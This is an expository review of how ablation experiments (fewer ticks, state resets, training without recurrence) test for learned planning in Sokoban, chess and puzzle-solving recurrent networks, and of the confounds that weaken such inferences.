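# Ablation Tests of Learned Planning in Neural Networks

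## What it means to say a network plans, and what removing a part can show

Ablation means removing part of a neural network, or overwriting its activations (the numbers the network computes on a given input), to see what changes. Researchers use it to find out what a network's parts do, and have used it to look for planning. Some networks that play games or write text behave as if they work things out ahead of time, although nobody gave them code for trying out moves or a simulator to try them in. If one part of such a network is responsible for this behavior, removing it should make the network play or write worse. A drop in performance is weaker evidence of planning if something else could have caused it.

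Planning means choosing an action by working out the consequences of possible future actions. Look-ahead is the part of planning in which a network computes or represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. A network can instead use a heuristic, a rule that maps the present state to an action without considering later ones. Heuristics can produce good moves. In chess, a knight that attacks two pieces at once (a fork) often wins one of them, and a network could learn to play forks purely from what they look like on the board (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*).

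### A push that loses the level

Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s, illustrates the difference on a small scale. A warehouse keeper walks up, down, left or right on a grid and has to get every box onto a target square. The keeper pushes a box one square by walking into it, but cannot pull boxes. If a wall or another box is in the way, neither the keeper nor the box moves. In the level below, W is a wall, a dot is floor, K is the keeper, A and B are boxes, and 1 and 2 are the targets.

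```
W W W W W W W W
W . . . W W W W
W K A 1 . B 2 W
W W W W W W W W
```

Box A is one square to the left of target 1. The heuristic "push a box onto a target whenever you can" would put A on target 1, which makes the level unsolvable. Target 1 is the only way into the corridor that holds box B, and A now blocks it. The keeper cannot push A down because there is a wall below it. Pushing A up would require standing where that wall is, and pushing it left would require standing in the blocked corridor. The keeper can push A one square to the right, but then B stops it.

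In the solution, the keeper goes up, along the top row, and down across the empty target, then pushes B right onto target 2. After walking back the same way, it pushes A onto its target, for thirteen moves in all. Pushing A first is bad only because of its effect on a later push. But a better heuristic, such as "never plug a corridor that has a box in it", would also avoid the trap, so solving this one position does not show that a network looks ahead.

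The main Sokoban experiments take their levels from Boxoban, a dataset released by Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Each level is a 10×10 grid with walls round the edge, four boxes and four targets. The unfiltered set comes from a level generator and includes 900,000 training levels. For the medium and hard sets, Guez and colleagues kept levels that successively better networks had failed to solve. A network gains 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off, and gains 10 for finishing the level, so a greedy push gains a small reward immediately but may forfeit a much larger one later. The usual measure of performance is the solve rate, the share of levels solved.

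Trained networks fall into such traps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked at levels that their network solved only with extra computation at the start. Without it, the network pushed the first box to a target about four steps too early.

### Behaviour or mechanism

Researchers disagree about what counts as planning. Guez and colleagues noted that many definitions require explicit deliberation with a model of the environment. They imagined training a deep network on examples until it copied a planner almost perfectly. Under such a definition, the copy would not be planning, although it acts with the same foresight. They therefore judged planning by an agent's behaviour, and asked whether their agent generalised to new layouts, learned from little data and improved with more time to compute.

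The network solved 99% of unfiltered test levels after a billion training steps. Its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, more than it had seen in training. When the keeper was forced to stay still at the start of a level while the network kept computing, results on medium levels improved by about 5%.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) treat behaviour that looks like planning only as a reason to suspect planning, because other mechanisms might produce it in the environments studied. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They do not require an explicit world model, a separate component that simulates the environment, so a network trained on reward alone can qualify. But the evidence has to come from inside the network.

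Taufeeque and colleagues object that the 2019 paper never defined internal planning precisely, and they distinguish plans from search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can predict those actions from its activations, and if editing the activations changes the plan to match. A network that searches must also form several candidate plans, value each one and choose the best. They found that their Sokoban network causally represents a plan and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. Jenner and colleagues similarly claim only that a chess network looks ahead along a single line of play, and they did not test whether it compares several.

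Predicting a network's future action from its activations does not by itself show that the network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a study of language models, describes a hypothetical model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could probably predict many of its later outputs, yet counting in twos takes no planning. The paper uses the term "planning" only when an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it.

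A network's moves can also understate its ability, because it may look ahead internally and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which a network's middle layers favour the winning move but its final output does not. Tests for look-ahead gave much the same pattern on these puzzles as on solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. When the researchers steered the network away from its late-layer preference for safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

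What an ablation can show depends on how planning is defined. If planning is defined by behaviour, testing the intact network settles whether it plans, and removing parts can only show which ones the behaviour depends on. If planning is defined as an internal computation, ablation can provide evidence about whether the network plans. This use is more ambitious because it requires inferring what the removed part computed from a drop in performance.

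### Two networks without a search procedure

The main test network for Sokoban is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), also called "Deep Repeating ConvLSTM" in later papers. Guez and colleagues trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights in response to reward without giving it a model of the game's rules. An LSTM is a recurrent unit that repeatedly applies the same weights to a stored state, with gates that control what it keeps and overwrites. In a ConvLSTM, that state is a stack of grids, called channels, each the shape of the board with one number per square. Each square's update depends on the squares around it.

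DRC(D,N) has D of these layers, stacked, and runs the whole stack N times for every environment step, which is one move in the game. Each run is a tick. A small encoder first turns the picture of the board at step t into an input i_t. If f stands for one tick, the state after the step is

s_t = f(f(… f(s_{t−1}, i_t) …, i_t), i_t), with f applied N times.

The state s = (c_1, …, c_D, h_1, …, h_D) holds two sets of grids for each layer. The cell state c_d is the layer's own store, and h_d is the output it passes on. After the last tick, a block of ordinary layers turns h_D and the encoded board into a probability for each possible move and an estimate of future reward.

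The version that most studies use, DRC(3,3), has 32 channels in each h_d and about 1.29 million parameters, and it computes nine layers in sequence before each move. Within an environment step, each extra tick adds computation on the same board. Between steps, s_{t−1} carries over whatever the network computed earlier. The whole Sokoban board is visible, so the network needs no memory to know where the boxes are, but it can store a half-finished route in its recurrent state and continue it at the next move.

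For chess, the main subject is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which Jenner and colleagues describe as the strongest neural chess engine of its time. The full engine pairs a network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and spends most effort on the promising ones. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which takes a board and gives a probability to every legal move in a single pass. Without search, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It learned by supervised training on the output of an earlier model's tree search, which makes it similar to the imitator in Guez and colleagues' thought experiment.

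The policy network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with one token (one input position) for each of the 64 squares. It has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, and about 109 million parameters. An attention head moves information between positions. For every pair of squares, it computes a weight, called an attention entry, that sets how much one square takes in from the other. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and the whole network has about 1.5 million.

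The score of a move depends only on the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that earlier layers might keep information about future moves on the squares of those moves, which would give an experimenter specific activations to remove. They also fine-tuned the network to use only the current board, whereas the original also took in past positions. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), uses the same version and describes its performance as equivalent to the original's.

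### Measuring the loss

Chess experiments usually measure damage in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct move. In one experiment, Jenner and colleagues replaced the activation of a single square in layer 10 with the activation from a slightly altered board. They chose the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. The log odds of the correct current move fell by 1.88 on average.

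Lowering the log odds by 1.88 multiplies the odds by e^−1.88, or about 0.15. If the network gives the right move a probability of 50%, the odds fall from 1 to 1 to about 0.15 to 1, which is a probability of about 13%. The same reduction lowers a probability of 90% to 58%, but 99% only to 94%. It can therefore make the network choose the wrong move in one puzzle and leave its choice unchanged in another.

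The solve rate is a cruder measure. It doesn't reflect damage that never changes the chosen move, and it magnifies damage that does, because a single wrong push can lose a level. Taufeeque and colleagues give 30 steps as the median solution length for the unfiltered training levels. If an ablation added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 30 steps, the network would lose 26% of the levels it would otherwise solve (1 − 0.99^30). That drop looks like the loss of a major ability, but the ablation might only have made the network slightly more error-prone.

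The solve rate also cannot fall on problems that the network already gets wrong. On the puzzles the network failed, Sandmann and colleagues could test for look-ahead only because the network still gave the winning move some probability, and a drop in that probability lowers the log odds.

### The inference and its gap

In its plainest form the argument from ablation has two premises:

1. If a part does look-ahead, removing it hurts performance.
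2. Removing this part hurts performance.

If removing a part stops a network from solving levels, it does not follow that the part does look-ahead. The DRC's encoder is a counterexample. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two small convolutions without nonlinearity, so each of its outputs is a weighted sum over a patch of the board, plus a constant. Such a sum cannot follow a box through a series of pushes. Yet without the encoder the network will solve hardly any levels, because the remaining layers no longer receive the board.

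For almost any part, something other than lost planning could explain why removing it hurts performance. The removal may do general damage by destroying information that every move needs, such as the location of walls, whether or not the position calls for foresight. It may cause a distribution shift, in which later layers go wrong because they receive activations unlike those in training. The extent of this shift depends on the replacement value the experimenter uses. Or the part may have served as memory, so that removing it erases information from earlier steps that had nothing to do with future moves.

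A drop in performance is still evidence of look-ahead, and it is stronger evidence the more likely the drop is under look-ahead than under other explanations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that removing a part that does look-ahead hurts performance 95% of the time, and removing a part with some other job hurts it 60% of the time. After seeing a drop, someone who started at 50% should put the probability of look-ahead at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61%, which is only a little higher.

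Suppose that removing a part of the network lowers performance on positions that need foresight but not on other positions. If this would happen half the time when the part does look-ahead and one time in twenty when it does any other job, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the part does look-ahead should raise that to 91%. Researchers control for general damage to try to get this more specific evidence, rather than just a general drop in performance.

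Removing a part of a network that does look-ahead can reduce performance only slightly. The network may hold the same information in two places, or its remaining parts may change their contribution and make up for the loss (self-repair). A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the part had no role in look-ahead.

### Removal before training and after it

Experimenters can remove part of a network before or after training. In a training-time ablation, they train a new network without the part. Guez and colleagues did this when they compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and no repetition, and with DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times. Such comparisons avoid distribution shift because every layer has learned to work with the inputs it gets.

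The new network, however, has had a whole training run to find another way to play. If it does as well as the original, the part was not needed to learn the game, though the original may still have relied on it. If it does worse, the cause may be something other than look-ahead, such as having fewer parameters. DRC(1,9), for instance, has only as many parameters as DRC(1,1), the smallest network in the comparison.

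A test-time ablation removes a part from a trained network without training it further. It tests the same network whose behaviour raised the question, and a drop in performance shows that this network depends on the part in some way. However, distribution shift and self-repair can distort the result. Test-time ablation and training without the part can give opposite answers without contradicting each other. For example, a network may lose most of its skill when an experimenter cuts its recurrence, while another network trained without recurrence plays just as well.

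## Training networks without recurrence

An ablation that trains a network without recurrence is easiest to interpret if the recurrent network and its variant train on the same levels for the same number of steps and differ only in recurrence. This is hard to arrange for the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which is recurrent both in its ticks within a move and in the state it carries between moves. A variant can lack one kind of recurrence and keep the other, so the meaning of a result depends on what the experimenters removed.

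### The Sokoban comparisons

Guez and colleagues made the comparisons that later work on planning in Sokoban starts from. They trained several versions of DRC(D,N), which has D layers and N ticks, alongside other kinds of networks. Their CNN has nine convolutional layers, each of which runs once. Their ResNet has 27 such layers, some of which add their output to their input. The 1D LSTM(3,3) has three layers and three ticks like DRC(3,3), but it loses the grid because it compresses the encoded board into a list of 200 numbers. The solve rates below are for unfiltered test levels. Exact figures are for networks trained for a billion steps.

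| Network | Layer runs per move | Repeats layers within a move | Carries state between moves | Parameters (millions) | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | yes | yes | 2.04 | 99% |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | no | yes | about 2.9 (estimate) | similar to DRC(3,3) |
| DRC(1,9) | 9 | yes | yes | 1.75 | lower than DRC(3,3) |
| DRC(1,1), state reset at every move | 1 | no | no | 1.75 | about 95% |
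| ResNet | 27 | no | no | 52.6 | 96% |
| CNN | 9 | no | no | 2.09 | 92% |
| 1D LSTM(3,3) | 9 | yes | yes | 2.15 | 74% |

Guez and colleagues give no parameter count for DRC(9,1), so the estimate comes from the difference between DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1), which is about 145,000 parameters per extra layer. Their DRC(3,3) is larger than the version most later studies use.

The feedforward networks, which have neither kind of recurrence, score lower than DRC(3,3). A shortage of parameters does not explain the gap, since the CNN has almost exactly as many as DRC(3,3) and the ResNet has about 26 times as many. Recurrence is not enough for a good score either, because the 1D LSTM has both kinds and scores lowest in the table. Guez and colleagues concluded that capacity and repeated computation both contribute, and that storing the state as a grid also helps in these puzzles.

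The gap between the networks was much wider early in training. After 20 million steps, DRC(3,3) solved 80% of the test levels, the CNN 25%, the ResNet 14% and the 1D LSTM 5%. After a billion steps, the CNN was seven percentage points behind DRC(3,3) and the ResNet was three behind. Much of the DRC's advantage therefore comes from learning faster.

The same experiments included three networks with planning built into their design, and all three scored below the plain CNN. I2A, which rolls a learned model of the game forward for 15 steps, solved 84% of levels (its original paper reported 90% under a somewhat different training setup). ATreeC, which builds a small search tree inside the network, solved 57%. The Value Iteration Network, whose layers imitate a standard planning algorithm for finding the value of each state, solved 56%. Solve rates therefore rank architectures by how well they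 learn Sokoban, regardless of whether planning is built in.

### Taking away the repeated ticks

On unfiltered levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first and then reached a similar solve rate. Guez and colleagues also trained both networks on medium levels, which are harder. DRC(9,1) again started slowly, but after a billion steps it solved 94% of levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). If repeated ticks were what allowed a DRC to work out longer sequences of moves, the network without them should have fallen furthest behind on the harder levels, but it did better than DRC(3,3) there.

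DRC(9,1) is still recurrent, however, because each of its nine layers starts from its state at the end of the previous move, and the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next move. A partial plan could therefore persist from move to move. The result shows that a DRC can use more layers in place of repeated ticks, but not whether it can work without memory between moves.

The closest test of training without recurrence is a DRC(1,1) that Guez and colleagues trained to filter levels for the medium set. They reset its state at every move, so it runs one ConvLSTM layer once from a blank state, without recurrence, and its choice depends only on the current board. It solved around 95% of the easy levels, more than the CNN and one percentage point less than the ResNet, although Guez and colleagues do not say how long they trained it.

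This result weakens any argument that a network plans in its recurrent state because it solves most unfiltered Sokoban levels. If a network with no memory and little depth solves 19 levels in 20, recurrence can account for only the last few percentage points of the solve rate. Heuristics may be enough to solve most unfiltered levels. The result does not prove this, because a network without memory can still look ahead from scratch on each new board, though this one would have to do so within two encoder convolutions, one ConvLSTM layer and a small block of ordinary layers.

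The last few points could still matter, since going from 95% to 99% removes four failures out of five. The medium levels can show this difference, but they exaggerate it, because a generated level entered the medium set only if the state-reset network failed it ten times. That network must therefore do very badly on the set, and a recurrent network that solves over 90% of it looks far better. A second state-reset network with a different random initialization would probably solve some of these levels, because it would make different mistakes.

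A cleaner test would compare DRC(3,3), or DRC(9,1), with a copy trained with its state reset at every move. The two would have the same parameters and computation per move, and would differ only in memory between moves. Guez and colleagues report no such pair, and their other comparisons change several things at once. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 points worse on test levels than on training levels, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. On levels with seven boxes, DRC(1,1)'s performance fell by 18.5%, about five times as much as DRC(3,3)'s. DRC(1,1) has fewer layers as well as fewer ticks, so either could explain why it generalises less well.

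### Parts that proved not critical

Guez and colleagues also removed smaller parts of DRC(3,3), one at a time, and retrained it on Sokoban. They first replaced the ConvLSTM with simpler recurrent layers. A gated layer without a separate cell state has half as many parameters as the ConvLSTM and performed nearly as well. A layer with no gates has a quarter as many, but its training was unstable and its results varied widely between runs. A DRC therefore seems to need some gating to learn well, but not a separate cell state.

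Guez and colleagues then removed three connections. Pool-and-inject takes the maximum and the average of each channel over the whole board and supplies the result to every square at the next tick. Without it, the network learned much more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. The top-down connection carries the top layer's output back to the bottom layer. Removing it made runs vary more and lowered the final performance slightly. The last connection takes the encoded board directly to the output layers. Removing it made little difference, which they attributed to every recurrent layer already receiving the encoded board. They concluded that none of the three is critical to performance.

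"Not critical" here means that a DRC can learn Sokoban without the connection, though the original DRC(3,3) may still use it heavily. Pooling is the quick way to move information across the board, because a 3×3 convolution moves it only one square at a time. But DRC(3,3) applies nine such convolutions per move, which is enough to cross the eight squares between the outer walls. A network trained without pooling can learn this slower route, but one trained with pooling may never learn it and might play badly if an experimenter removed the pooling afterwards. Similarly, the gated layer shows that a network can store what it needs outside the cell state, but it does not show where a trained ConvLSTM keeps its plans, if it has any.

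### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In 2025 and 2026, researchers carried out a similar series of removals on small recurrent networks that solve puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network (HRM) with 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules, each a four-layer transformer with its own state. If x is the encoded puzzle, z_L the low-level state and z_H the high-level state, one cycle is

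z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times, then z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once.

After N cycles the network decodes an answer from z_H, which completes one segment. It can then start another segment from its current state, up to a total of 16. During training, the network receives an error signal after each segment, a technique called deep supervision. The segments form an outer loop around the two modules, so HRM, like the DRC, is recurrent at more than one level.

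Wang and colleagues tested HRM on three kinds of puzzle, with about 1,000 training examples each. Sudoku-Extreme puzzles require a good solver program to backtrack 22 times on average. In Maze-Hard, the network has to find the shortest path through a 30×30 maze, a path that is always more than 110 steps long. In ARC-AGI, it has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The baseline, "direct prediction", is a transformer of the same size that answers in one pass. The table also includes the later Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has one version with attention and another with a simpler layer in its place.

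| Model | Parameters (millions) | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 27 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM, with attention | 7 | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM, without attention | 5 (Sudoku), 19 (other tasks) | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Wang and colleagues credited HRM's gain on ARC-AGI-1 to its hierarchical design and its learned rule for when to stop. But the direct-prediction baseline lacks both the outer loop and the hierarchy, so the comparison doesn't show which one matters. In August 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, separated the two in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. ARC Prize first tested HRM on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, where it scored 32%, below its 41% on public ones but still impressive for such a small model. It then retrained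 HRM with one thing changed at a time.

The hierarchy of two modules made little difference to HRM's score. A plain transformer of the same size, run in the same outer loop and trained the same way, scored within about five points of HRM with no tuning of its settings. With a single outer loop, the two scored the same. The outer loop had much more effect. Going from one loop to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.

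ARC Prize also varied the number of loops separately for training and for use. A network trained with up to 16 loops but run with only one scored more than 15 points higher than a network both trained and run with one. Much of the benefit of recurrence thus came from training, which produced better weights, and running the extra loops on a new puzzle added less. Similarly, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that a released copy of TRM reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step.

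### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two four-layer networks with one two-layer network, TRM, and raised the scores. TRM keeps two states, a current answer y and a working state z. It updates z six times, then y once, and runs this cycle three times per segment. She also retrained TRM with parts removed or changed and tested it on Sudoku-Extreme, where the full model scores 87.4%. Accuracy fell to 82.4% with separate networks for the two updates, and to 73.7% with two cycles of two z-updates each. It fell to 71.9% with a single state in place of y and z, and to 77.6% with z split into several states.

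Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that two states should be the right number because a network with only one has to store its current answer and its reasoning in the same place, while a network with more than two splits up something that needs no splitting. A later experiment is evidence against the first claim. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained a single-state network with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation as TRM. In its plain form, it solved 99.3% of the training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles, so it had memorised the training set. They then made each channel of the state a running average of the network's outputs, with fast averages in some channels and slow ones in others, and let the network read its answer only from the slow channels. Test accuracy rose to 91.2%, compared with 88.4% for the best TRM run in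 the same setup.

So the second state was not needed to solve Sudoku. Glass and colleagues argue that it slowed and restricted the flow of information to the answer, which discourages memorisation, and that averaging has the same effect by a different means. Accuracy dropped from 87.4% to 71.9% because the ablation removed one remedy for overfitting from a design that had no substitute for it.

Removing recurrence altogether lowers accuracy much more on these Sudokus. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compares HRM with four networks of 25 to 28 million parameters trained on Sudoku-Extreme. Two are transformers that update a single state over 16 steps, and their best checkpoints solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 test puzzles. A transformer that makes one pass solved at most 0.4%. A GRU, which is recurrent along the list of puzzle cells but passes through it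 only once, solved none. The better of the two looping transformers slightly beat HRM, so hierarchy again gave no clear gain.

Removing recurrence lowers scores by a few points in Sokoban but to nearly zero in Sudoku-Extreme, which may be due to differences between the tasks. A Sokoban network chooses one move, sees the new board, and chooses again, so even a network without recurrence acts in a loop. A Sudoku network in these experiments must fill in the whole grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Rodrigues and Kang's one-pass transformer got about 61% of cells right but solved almost no puzzles. The amount of training data also matters. The accuracy of Wang and colleagues' one-pass baseline rose from zero to 16.9% when they trained it on 3.8 million Sudokus instead of 1,000.

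### How far these models support a claim of planning

Wang and colleagues make the strongest claim, that HRM's high-level module is responsible for "slow, abstract planning" and the low-level one handles detailed computation. Their evidence is mostly indirect. They decoded the network's provisional answers partway through its computation. On Sudoku, these looked like depth-first search with backtracking, and on mazes, like exploring several candidate paths and then pruning them. They also say they cannot yet determine which algorithm HRM carries out.

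The tasks also limit the claim. Sudoku doesn't fit the definition of planning well, because filling a cell adds to an answer but changes nothing in the world. Mazes fit better, since the output is a route, but the network outputs the whole route at once and never has to act on part of it. The experiments show that a network can refine a solution over many steps, which planning would also require.

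Rodrigues and Kang tested the division of labour between the two modules in the released HRM models. On mazes, they replaced either the high-level or the low-level state with the corresponding state from a different maze, a form of activation patching. Replacing the low-level state from the fifth step onwards reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the final step. The low-level state, which was supposed to handle details, therefore seems to hold the route while HRM is forming it. They describe HRM as iteratively refining a solution, and do not make the stronger claim that one module plans for the other.

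Jolicoeur-Martineau drops the hierarchical interpretation. She treats y as the current answer and z as working memory, comparable to a chain of thought. She writes about recursive reasoning and does not claim that TRM plans. She says it remains an open question why recursion helps so much more than a larger and deeper network. She suspects it has to do with overfitting but offers no theory.

### Capacity and compute

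Removing repetition from a network also changes its parameter count or its computation, because repeating a layer adds only computation, while a new layer adds both. DRC(9,1), DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,9) all run nine layers per move and so match in computation, but they have roughly 2.9, 2.0 and 1.75 million parameters. This difference could help explain why DRC(9,1) did better on medium levels and DRC(1,9) did worse on unfiltered ones. An experimenter could widen the layers of DRC(1,9) to match the parameter count of DRC(3,3), but each run would then take more computation.

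Comparing networks with the same total number of parameters can still be misleading. The CNN and DRC(3,3) each have about two million parameters, but roughly 1.6 million of DRC(3,3)'s are outside its recurrent layers. Its three recurrent layers, which would do any repeated look-ahead, have about 435,000. Nobody knows how much of the seven-point gap comes from this difference in how the parameters are distributed.

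Rodrigues and Kang held parameters roughly constant and concluded that recurrence, rather than parameter count, explains performance on Sudoku. However, their looping transformer runs its eight layers 16 times, so it uses 16 times the computation of the one-pass version. A one-pass network with the same computation would need 128 layers and about 16 times the parameters. Wang and colleagues trained deeper one-pass transformers on Sudoku and found that extra depth helped, but even very deep ones performed far worse than HRM. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that computation alone explains the result. ARC Prize acknowledges the same problem in its own comparison, where HRM used more computation than the transformer that nearly equalled it.

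### Ease of training

A variant can also do worse because it is harder to train, even if its weights could in principle encode an equally good solution. A direct way to test for this is to change how the network learns without changing its computation. Jolicoeur-Martineau did this in one experiment with TRM. Training adjusts weights by tracing errors backwards through the network's steps. When she traced them through only the last two updates instead of the last full cycle of seven, TRM's accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 56.5%, although the network had the same number of parameters and ran the same number of steps on each puzzle. This drop was larger than the one from removing the second state.

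Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment with arithmetic in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*. They trained a recurrent network on numbers up to 101 and tested it on numbers from 102 to 201, varying only how far back through the recurrence they propagated the errors. Accuracy on the larger numbers was 7.9% with one setting and 65.5% with another, while accuracy on the training range was above 99% with both. They used a single random seed, so the exact figures may change with other seeds. Still, a researcher who saw such a gap between two architectures might well have concluded that the weaker one lacked an ability.

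Tuning can also create performance gaps. Guez and colleagues tuned the training settings for the DRC on Sokoban, and for the ResNet they tried several architectures and kept the best one. Settings chosen for one DRC may work poorly for a variant such as DRC(1,9). The length of training can change which network does better. On a simple maze task, the Value Iteration Network had solved 80% of mazes after a million steps and DRC(3,3) had solved 30%, but after ten million steps the DRC led by 99% to 97%.

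Random variation between runs can be as large as the effects under study. Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice on Sudoku with different random seeds, and the runs ended at 70.0% and 84.6%. Two runs on mazes ended at 72.1% and 93.8%. These gaps are about as wide as the gap Jolicoeur-Martineau found between one state and two, and they arise because TRM tends to deteriorate late in training. Researchers can limit the problem by reporting each network's best checkpoint, as Rodrigues and Kang did, but choosing that checkpoint on the test puzzles favours networks whose scores fluctuate widely. Rodrigues and Kang's looping transformer fell from 51.4% at its best to 25.4% two epochs later.

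A mistake in the training data can affect results more than all of this. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's code rotated and reflected mazes without recomputing which of several equally short paths counted as the right answer. With corrected labels, the TRM baseline reached 94.5% on Maze-Hard, up from the published 85.3%. That 9.2-point gain is nearly as large as the 11-point gap between TRM and HRM in the original results.

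### The original network and its replacement

Even a perfectly controlled comparison would be between two networks with different weights. Wang and colleagues raise a version of this worry. They found that the high-level module's activity was more varied than the low-level module's, but called the evidence correlational. They write that one could test for a causal link by forcing that activity to be less varied and retraining, but that this might also disrupt training, which would make the result hard to interpret.

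Rodrigues and Kang's work on HRM includes both kinds of removal, with different results. Networks trained with one state do as well as HRM on Sudoku, so a network can learn the task without a separate high-level state. But when Rodrigues and Kang set the high-level state of the released HRM to zero at every step, the share of correctly filled cells fell by 19.3 points, so the trained HRM relies on that state.

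*Mimir* (2026) reports a reverse case, in which a small recurrent language model with HRM-style modules stopped working when the number of high-level cycles was changed after training. The paper concludes that the model had specialised to its training schedule, and that the failure did not show the schedule to be required. Training new models with other schedules would test whether it is.

In the training-time comparisons on Sokoban, an architecture with a recurrent grid state learns faster than the feedforward networks that Guez and colleagues tried, and ends a few points ahead. Repeated ticks and extra layers are both ways to reach this performance. The state-reset DRC(1,1), which has no recurrence, can solve nearly all the easy levels, so the DRC's success on them is poor evidence that it plans. A particular trained DRC(3,3) could still work out its route during its ticks and store it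 between moves. Testing that requires removing steps or memory from the trained network itself.

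## Cutting or adding recurrent steps in a trained network

Experimenters can alter the recurrent computation of a trained Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) without changing its weights. They can run fewer ticks per move, reset the hidden state between moves, or overwrite that state partway through a computation. They can also add thinking steps, in which the network keeps computing but no action takes effect, so the board stays the same. Each operation has its own side effects.

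| Operation | What the network loses or gains | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer ticks per move | Loses iterations of computation on the current board | The output layers read the state at a point where they never read it in training |
| State reset between moves | Loses any stored plan and any memory of past observations | The network has to work out ordinary facts about the board again |
| State corrupted midway | Loses its partial result | Later ticks receive a state unlike those in training |
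| Thinking steps | Gains iterations of computation | The state may drift outside its usual range |

### Running fewer ticks or loops

If DRC(3,3) runs for one tick per move instead of three, it runs three layers before each move instead of nine. Details of the board can then travel only three squares, except through the pooled averages and maxima. This could shorten the network's look-ahead, but it could also delay information that a heuristic needs, such as the position of the nearest free target.

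A drop in solve rate could also come from a mismatch with training. The output layers learned to read the state after every third tick, so the weights may have settled into a three-tick cycle that makes the state usable only at the end. An experimenter can test this by running four, five and six ticks as well as one and two. Each tick applies the same weights to the same encoded board, so six ticks on one board are exactly one normal step plus one thinking step. If the solve rate fell at four and five ticks and recovered at six, the network would depend on the cycle, and interrupting it would explain some of the drop from running fewer ticks.

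Taufeeque and colleagues tracked how the plan changed across ticks without removing any. They trained a probe to predict the direction in which a box will next leave each square, and compared its predictions with the network's later actions. The predicted plan grew longer and more accurate over the first steps of a level, including from tick to tick within a step. Each tick therefore seems to contribute to the plan, though a probe cannot measure how much worse the network would play without it.

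Researchers have tested truncation more directly in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives results for a six-block model trained with exactly two loops. Its held-out loss (lower is better) was 2.93 with two loops, 5.01 with one, 3.03 with three and 3.53 with six. Extra loops only add computation, so the higher loss at three and six loops must come from using a different number of loops than in training. Some of the much larger increase at one loop could have the same cause.

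In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) chose a task where every intermediate result has a known correct value. The network reads the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and must name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. In a network that runs four layers eight times, they stopped the loop early and applied the output layers to the unfinished state. After t loops, the network named the node t hops from the start, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at the fourth hop to 1.00 at the seventh. Stopping early thus gave the correct answer for fewer hops, as expected if stopping only removed computation. For each loop count they tried, only one training run showed this pattern cleanly.

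How much each loop contributes depends on how many loops the network had in training. In most runs with 16 loops, the network advanced about one hop per loop and finished by the twelfth. With four loops of eight layers, it made several hops in each. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), similar networks advanced one or two nodes per loop and then held the right answer, even when they ran for more loops than in training. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports that answers on an object-tracking task improve gradually with each pass. These experiments don't test planning, because following links or tracking an object involves no choice between actions.

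### Resetting the state between moves

A reset erases everything the network has carried over from earlier moves, which in many games includes facts about the world. If the network sees only a small part of the map at a time, a reset erases its memory of the rest, and a drop in performance may show only that the network needs to remember where things are.

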